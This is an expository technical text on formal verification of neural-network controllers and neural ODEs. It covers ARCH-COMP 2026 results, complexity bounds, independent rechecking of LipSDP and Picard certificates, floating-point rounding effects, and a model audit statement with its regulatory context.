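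Sayed and colleagues consider any chance of missing an unsafe trajectory unacceptable in safety-critical systems. This seems too strict, since a few times more samples can make that chance very small. If every patch covers a thousandth of the surface, 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples and 99.9999% takes about 13,800. The number of state variables is a bigger obstacle. With patches a tenth as wide as the ball, each additional variable multiplies the number of samples by roughly ten. SLR also needs a certified bound for λ, because a bound estimated from samples would invalidate the stated confidence. GoTube, a 2022 successor that handles longer time spans, gives the same kind of guarantee.

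### The 2026 competition

In the ARCH-COMP results for 2026, four tools tried to verify 12 benchmarks in which a neural network controls a plant. CORA used polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both used Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach bounded the network with linear functions and JuliaReach used zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous feedback, as in the pendulum example, so the table gives selected results from only the other three tools, with the time each proof took.

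| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Airplane | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
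| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

No tool is best on every problem, so an UNKNOWN from one is a good reason to try another. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction as the full set. CROWN-Reach proved it safe from the full set by splitting that set into 1,024 pieces. For violations, CORA and JuliaReach also enclosed the violating trajectory, which rules out a false alarm caused by solver error.

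The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, and both steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The developers trained the standard one on individual states and the robust one on sets of states, so that the whole set of possible outputs affected the robust controller's weights. CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly to prove the standard controller safe, and took 180 times as long as it did for the robust one. A developer who expects an audit can therefore save far more verification time through training than the auditor can by switching tools.

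Spacecraft docking remained unsolved. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. Simulations look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, but that can't fully explain the failure, because the limit is only checked against the enclosure and doesn't affect its growth. The plant is linear, so a plausible cause is the error that CORA adds every second when it encloses the network's output.

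For example, suppose the state x changes by u = −0.5x at each step, so the distance between any two trajectories halves. A tool that keeps only the ranges of x and u loses the link between them, so it computes a range for x + u that is 1.5 times as wide as that of x. After 40 steps, the enclosure is 11 million times its original width, while the true set has shrunk almost to a point. CORA's polynomial zonotopes keep such links, but only up to the approximation error in each layer.

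Docking also leaves little margin, since the speed in the worst corner of the starting set is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach did prove safety after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198. The cart-pole benchmark, whose controller acts every 0.02 seconds, is also unproved for the full starting set. CORA proved it only for a set with sides 40% as long as the original's.

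Some proofs cover only part of the benchmark problem. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations each second, but the tools checked only fixed strategies, such as always choosing the middle one. Their proofs don't cover a pilot who varies the choice. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved cases has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

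### How hard verification can get

Better tools will not remove every UNKNOWN. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification is hard even for neural ODEs with five state variables. Their vector fields are Lipschitz and piecewise affine, like those of ReLU networks, and change at whole-number times. Verification here means deciding whether any trajectory from a given convex set of starting states enters a given convex target set. The answer depends on how the problem limits the number of time steps, T.

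| Limit on time | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T steps, with T written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| T steps, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

If the limit on the number of steps is written in tally marks, it can't exceed the length of the problem's description, and the problem is NP-complete. A violation then has a short proof, a starting state whose trajectory anyone can recompute, but no known method finds such a state quickly in every case. If the limit is written in binary, 100 digits can specify about 10³⁰ steps, and the worst case provably takes more than polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm answers the question correctly for every system.

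The proof constructs a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the state variables store the machine's memory as base-4 numbers whose digits are all 1 or 3. Each pass through the network carries out part of a step of the machine, and the trajectory reaches the target only if the machine accepts its input. A convex starting set must also contain numbers with other digits, which don't represent valid memory. No continuous function can filter them out in advance, so another variable records the first invalid digit the machine reads and permanently keeps that trajectory out of the target. The fifth variable comes from converting the network into a differential equation.

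The theorem concerns a discretised trajectory. A solver with step size 1 applies the affine part of the vector field and then the activation part, which reproduces the network exactly. The true solution exists and is unique by the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, but it generally passes through different states. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the continuous solutions of such equations can simulate a computer. The result therefore applies to a neural ODE run in software with this solver, but it may not hold for a physical plant.

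It is also a worst-case result. The constructed network multiplies a variable by 4 whenever it moves along the machine's memory, so small differences between starting states keep growing. Bournez and colleagues expect the two harder cases in the table to disappear for networks that never increase distances, but they haven't proved it. In a continuous system with negative μ, an auditor can often replace a long enclosure with a short one that ends inside an invariant set. In the test case, the disc of radius 0.5 around the origin is invariant and contains the box at time 1, so the enclosure up to time 1 is enough to show that the state stays in the disc at all later times.

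## Checking a certificate and stating what it proves

Almost every bound and enclosure described so far comes from software, and a fault in that software can produce a false certificate. Many tools can output evidence along with the answer, such as the multipliers behind a LipSDP bound, and an auditor can check that evidence with a much simpler program instead of trusting the tool.

### How a tool can give a wrong answer

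Some faults in certifiers are ordinary coding errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a program that used Lipschitz bounds to certify that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer. The paper reports two bugs and a rounding fault, each of which could make the program certify images wrongly. In one test with 10,000 handwritten digits, the program reported the network as both correct and robust on 98.42% of them, but for 8,682 of the images it had certified, the researchers found a change within the stated limit that altered the answer.

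Solver tolerances are another source of error. LipSDP finds its bound by solving a semidefinite program. *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) explains that numerical solvers for such programs accept equations that hold to within a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸, and matrices with slightly negative eigenvalues when the problem requires eigenvalues of at least zero. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) notes that the output therefore usually violates the constraints.

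Proving the solver correct doesn't remove this problem. Hart (2026), in *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming*, wrote a solver by hand and directed the AI model Claude to produce a machine-checked proof for it, apparently the first for a semidefinite programming solver. The proof shows that if the solver stops because it has met its accuracy standard, its answer approximately satisfies the conditions for an optimum, but it treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, which they are not. Hart points out that checking a single output doesn't show that the code works in general, but an auditor certifying one model needs only that output to be right.

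### Rechecking a LipSDP bound

For the test case x' = −2x + W tanh(x), suppose the developer claims that L ≤ 2.89 and supplies ρ = 8.35 and a multiplier of 4 for each neuron. The LipSDP condition then requires that the matrix

[[4.35, 0, −4, 3], [0, 4.35, −3, −4], [−4, −3, 5.75, 0], [3, −4, 0, 5.75]]

has no negative eigenvalue. The entry 4.35 is ρ − 4, the entry 5.75 is 2 × 4 − 2.25, and the upper right block is 2W − 4I.

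The auditor can check this by Gaussian elimination. Using the first two rows to clear the entries below them leaves 5.75 − 25/4.35 = 1/348 in each of the last two diagonal positions, with zeros between them. The pivots (the diagonal entries after elimination) are therefore 87/20, 87/20, 1/348 and 1/348. A symmetric matrix whose pivots are all positive has only positive eigenvalues. Since 2.89² = 8.3521 is more than 8.35, this proves the claim without any rounding.

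Suppose the developer instead copies the solver's optimum to three decimals, with ρ = 8.329 and multipliers of 4.329. The last two pivots become −0.000002. The smallest eigenvalue is about −8 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept the matrix. The claim is still false because the square of the true constant is 8.3290014. This error is harmless, but the auditor can only know that after checking.

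The repair is to keep the multipliers and raise ρ. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) shows that for a network with one hidden layer, some ρ always works once the multipliers are large enough. For the test case with both multipliers equal to λ, the smallest valid value is

ρ = 4 + (λ² + 9)/(2λ − 2.25).

With λ = 4 this is 8.348, which rounds up to 8.35. The solver's multipliers only need to be roughly right, because the auditor can round them to convenient numbers and recompute ρ.

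For larger matrices the auditor has a choice of methods:

- **Exact fractions.** Stored weights are binary fractions, so converting them loses nothing. *Improving the lower bound on the Laughlin gap* (2026), a paper in quantum physics, checks its matrices by exact elimination and by a second exact test, and runs every certificate through at least two independently written programs. The fractions can become very long during elimination.
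- **Principal minors.** *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) computes the determinants of all the submatrices formed by choosing the same rows and columns. If none is negative, neither is any eigenvalue. This takes only addition and multiplication, but a 20 by 20 matrix has over a million such determinants.
- **Interval arithmetic.** *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) replaces each number with an interval that contains it and then eliminates. If every pivot's interval is positive, the matrix passes.
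- **Floating point with an error bound.** Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, gives a fast test that uses only standard floating-point operations and accounts for every possible rounding error.

The last two methods can't confirm that a matrix is positive semidefinite if it has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, because the slightest rounding could make that eigenvalue negative. A developer should therefore leave a margin, such as the gap between 8.348 and 8.35. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes methods that reserve such a margin before the solver runs, so that it can absorb the solver's errors.

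Exact arithmetic can't save a wrong theorem. In the network that Pauli and colleagues used to disprove LipSDP-Network, the matrix to check is

[[ρ, 0, 0], [0, 1, −1], [0, −1, 1]].

This matrix has no negative eigenvalue for any positive ρ, so a perfect checker would accept ρ = 0.000001 and certify L ≤ 0.001 for a network whose true constant is about 1. The auditor must also check that the multipliers form a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, as the LipSDP theorem requires.

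### Rounding in the deployed network

Rounding also affects the network when it runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network computed in floating point isn't a Lipschitz function. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no value of L bounds the change in output.

For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. In versions whose weights had been altered to amplify rounding, certificates also failed at the standard sizes. The worst case was a classifier of small photographs, where a search refuted 370 certificates (7.9%). The altered networks had nearly the same accuracy as the originals and identical Lipschitz constants, so an auditor who looked only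 at L would not have noticed the alteration.

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on the rounding. This lowers the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50% on handwritten digits and from 46.12% to 18.90% on the photographs, although measurements from a more precise run of the network raise the latter to 32.95%. The method computes matrix norms by Gram iteration in floating point and tracks the rounding error. For the photograph classifier this took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions.

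The theory covers activations that a computer evaluates exactly, such as ReLU, but not tanh. For a neural ODE with tanh, the auditor can treat rounding as an extra error in each solver step. In the test case from (1, 0), solved with 1,000 Euler steps per time unit in double precision, each step adds a rounding error below 10⁻¹⁵ if the tanh routine is accurate to 10⁻¹³. Since μ = −1.25, the earlier bound r/(1 − e^(μh)) shows that the accumulated rounding error stays below 10⁻¹² at all times. The auditor has to record the accuracy of tanh as an assumption, because the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correct rounding for addition and multiplication but only recommends it for functions like tanh.

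### Picard certificates

An enclosure of trajectories is harder to check than a matrix because it must hold for infinitely many solutions at infinitely many times. Qian and Platzer give a format for the evidence and a program that checks it. The format suits tools that use Taylor models. Here, a Taylor model is a polynomial r(z, t) in the starting state z and the time t, plus a remainder interval I.

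A Picard certificate is a chain of Taylor models, one for each time step. The checker must confirm three things: the first model covers all the starting states, the Picard operator maps each model into itself with a small margin, and the states at the end of each step lie inside the starting set of the next. The second condition generalises the earlier box test. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, it guarantees that the model contains a solution from each starting state, and this solution is unique because the vector field is polynomial.

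Their worked example is x' = x² with starts from 1 to 5/4 and a step of 1/8. The proposed model is

r(z, t) = z + z²t, I = [−1/8, 1/8].

Take any curve of the form r + e, where the error e stays in I. Its velocity is

(r + e)² = r² + 2re + e².

Over these starts and times, r lies between 1 and 3/2, so 2re lies between −3/8 and 3/8, and e² lies between 0 and 1/64. The velocity therefore differs from r² by something between −3/8 and 25/64. The integral of r² is z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3, so the curve that the Picard operator produces differs from r by

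z³t² + z⁴t³/3 + t × (a number between −3/8 and 25/64).

This difference lies between −3/64 and 21/256, or roughly −0.047 and 0.082, which is inside I. Therefore, for every starting value z from 1 to 5/4, a solution exists up to time 1/8 and stays within 1/8 of z + z²t. At the end of the step, the model contains states from 1 to 1.571, while the true range is 1.143 to 1.482. The next model in the chain has to start from a set that contains the entire wider range.

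Qian and Platzer express these proofs in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. They prove that every certificate that meets the conditions has a proof in this logic. Their faster checker is written in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. A theorem proved once in Lean guarantees that whenever the checker accepts a certificate for a safety statement, the statement is true.

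Certificates can run to hundreds of megabytes, too long for anyone to read, so the user supplies the safety statement separately. For one oscillator, the statement is that if x starts between 1.25 and 1.55 and y between 2.35 and 2.45, then y stays below 2.75 for 7 time units. The auditor has to read only this statement and check that it describes the right system.

### Eight accepted, nine rejected

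Qian and Platzer took ten safety problems with polynomial equations from past ARCH competitions and exported certificates from three tools, Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach. Between them, the tools solved eight of the problems and produced 17 certificates. The Lean checker accepted all 8 from Ariadne and rejected all 4 from Flow* and all 5 from JuliaReach.

| Problem | Variables | Steps (Ariadne) | Size (MiB) | Checking time (s) | Rejected certificates |
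|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 372 | 5.7 | 16 | Flow* |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 1,427 | 229 | 399 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Laub–Loomis, small starting set | 7 | 217 | 16 | 31 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Laub–Loomis, medium | 7 | 375 | 77 | 138 | JuliaReach |
| Laub–Loomis, large | 7 | 329 | 163 | 586 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Robertson reaction, first version | 3 | 10,001 | 61 | 103 | JuliaReach |
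| Robertson reaction, second version | 3 | 66,147 | 421 | 759 | None exported |
| Robertson reaction, third version | 3 | 134,888 | 767 | 1,833 | None exported |

In eight of the nine rejected certificates, the Picard operator failed to map the first step's model into itself. This doesn't prove the enclosures false, because an enclosure can contain every trajectory without meeting that condition. However, the rejections led Qian and Platzer to faults in both tools, and they used these faults to produce false enclosures for the equation x' = x².

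For initial values between 7/8 and 9/8 and one step of 1/1024, Flow* computed an upper bound that was too low by 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. It also reported SAFE for a limit that a true trajectory exceeds. Starting from x = 1, the integration routine that JuliaReach uses gave an upper bound of 1.1428554 at time 1/8, below the true value of 8/7 (about 1.1428571), and gave no warning.

These gaps are tiny, and a safety margin of 0.001 would have covered them. But the examples don't show how large the error could be in another problem. JuliaReach also proved several of the neural-network benchmarks described earlier. The new results don't show that those proofs are wrong, but they are a good reason to check them with a second tool.

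Users also have to trust the checker, although it is smaller. Because it runs as compiled code, they rely on Lean's compiler as well as the small core that checks Lean's proofs. A second checker, built on the theorem prover KeYmaera X, doesn't depend on Lean but is far slower. On the first Robertson problem, it took 459 seconds to check ten steps, while the Lean checker finished all 10,001 in 103 seconds.

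Both checkers handle only polynomial vector fields with rational coefficients, and Qian and Platzer tested no neural networks.

### Rewriting a tanh network as a polynomial system

A tanh network isn't polynomial, but extra variables can make it so. The slope of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), which is a polynomial in tanh(x) itself. In the test case, let y₁ = tanh(x₁) and y₂ = tanh(x₂). By the chain rule,

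x₁' = −2x₁ + 1.5y₂, x₂' = −2x₂ − 1.5y₁,

y₁' = (1 − y₁²)(−2x₁ + 1.5y₂), y₂' = (1 − y₂²)(−2x₂ − 1.5y₁).

This is a polynomial system of degree three in four variables. It is locally Lipschitz, so it has only one solution from each initial state. The original trajectory together with its tanh values is a solution, so if y₁ and y₂ start equal to tanh(x₁) and tanh(x₂), they stay equal to them. An enclosure of the polynomial system's solutions therefore also encloses the neural ODE's solutions.

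If the system starts at (1, 0), y₁ must start at tanh(1), which is irrational, so the auditor replaces it with an interval such as 0.76159 to 0.7616. If x₁ can start anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, then y₁ starts between 0.716 and 0.801, and the box formed by these ranges also contains false pairs such as x₁ = 0.9 with y₁ = 0.8. The equations keep the difference between x₁ and the inverse tanh of y₁ constant, so such a mismatch acts like a permanent error of up to 0.2 in the neuron's input, even though errors in the original system shrink. Cutting the range of x₁ into ten equal pieces reduces this error to 0.02.

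Each tanh unit in a larger network adds one variable. If the plant is linear in the state and in the network's output, a controller with k hidden layers gives polynomials of degree 2k + 1. A controller with two layers of 50 units would therefore add 100 variables and give polynomials of degree five, while the largest system in the Lean tests had seven variables. The rewriting makes the method applicable in principle, but for now the method is realistic only for very small networks.

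ReLU networks can't be rewritten this way. Solutions of polynomial differential equations are analytic in time, so a variable that is zero over some interval is zero for as long as the solution exists. The output of a ReLU unit can be zero for a while and then rise, so it can't be a variable in a polynomial system. An auditor would have to divide the state space along the kinks and carry out the proof on each piece separately.

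### The theorem itself in Lean

An auditor can also rely on a machine-checked proof of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem itself. *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs*, part of Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, contains machine-checked proofs that a solution exists, is unique, and depends on the starting state in a Lipschitz way. The solution is guaranteed to exist for time b/M, without the extra limit of 1/L.

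Mathlib's formal statement uses K for the Lipschitz constant and L for the bound on the speed, which may differ from a textbook's notation. In the test case, on the ball of radius 1 around (1, 0), an auditor who entered the Lipschitz constant, 2.89, as L would claim a guaranteed time of 0.35 instead of the 1/7 that follows from the speed bound of 7. The formal proof shows that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but the auditor still has to find these numbers and prove that a particular network meets the conditions.

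### A model audit statement

For the test case, a complete statement could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equation | x' = −2x + W tanh(x), W = [[0, 1.5], [−1.5, 0]]; no inputs or disturbances |
| Norm and units | Euclidean; both state variables and time have no physical units |
| Region | Every state in the plane, every time from 0 onwards |
| Lipschitz bound | L ≤ 2.89, by LipSDP-Neuron with multipliers of 4 and ρ = 8.35; pivots 87/20, 87/20, 1/348, 1/348 |
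| Solutions | Exactly one from every starting state, defined for all time |
| Convergence | μ ≤ −1.25, so the gap between two solutions after time t is at most e^(−1.25t) times its first value |
| Starting states for the safety claim | Each coordinate within 0.1 of (1, 0) |
| Safety claim | x₂ is above −0.3 at time 1 |
| Solver | Euler's method, 1,000 steps per time unit, double precision |
| Solver error from (1, 0) | At most 0.005 from the method and 10⁻¹² from rounding |
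| Assumed without proof | The tanh routine is accurate to 10⁻¹³; the hardware follows the IEEE standard; the deployed file contains these weights |

The safety claim follows from the earlier ball enclosure, which shows that x₂ is at least −0.18 at time 1 for every starting point in the square. Even with the solver error of about 0.005, x₂ is still above −0.19.

The statement does not support any of these claims:

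- **"The real system will behave like this."** That needs a bound ε on the difference between the model and the plant, which nobody has measured here.
- **"The system is safe."** The statement covers one limit on one variable at one moment, from one set of starts.
- **"The controller is safe with any plant."** Connecting the network to something else produces a new equation, which can diverge even though this one converges.
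- **"The guarantee carries over to a compressed version."** Rounding or pruning the weights changes the matrix W, and a larger solver step changes the error. Both require a new check.

### What standards and law ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. The audit statement fits this approach well because it proves stated properties over a stated set of inputs.

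The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate and to verify that the trained model is stable and robust under those conditions. The paper is guidance, not law. The Lipschitz and convergence bounds could serve as evidence of stability, but the paper also covers how the developer chose the operating conditions and the training data, which the statement doesn't address.

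Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare their accuracy. The article doesn't prescribe a method of proof. A bound on how errors grow is relevant to robustness, but it can't establish accuracy or cybersecurity. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).
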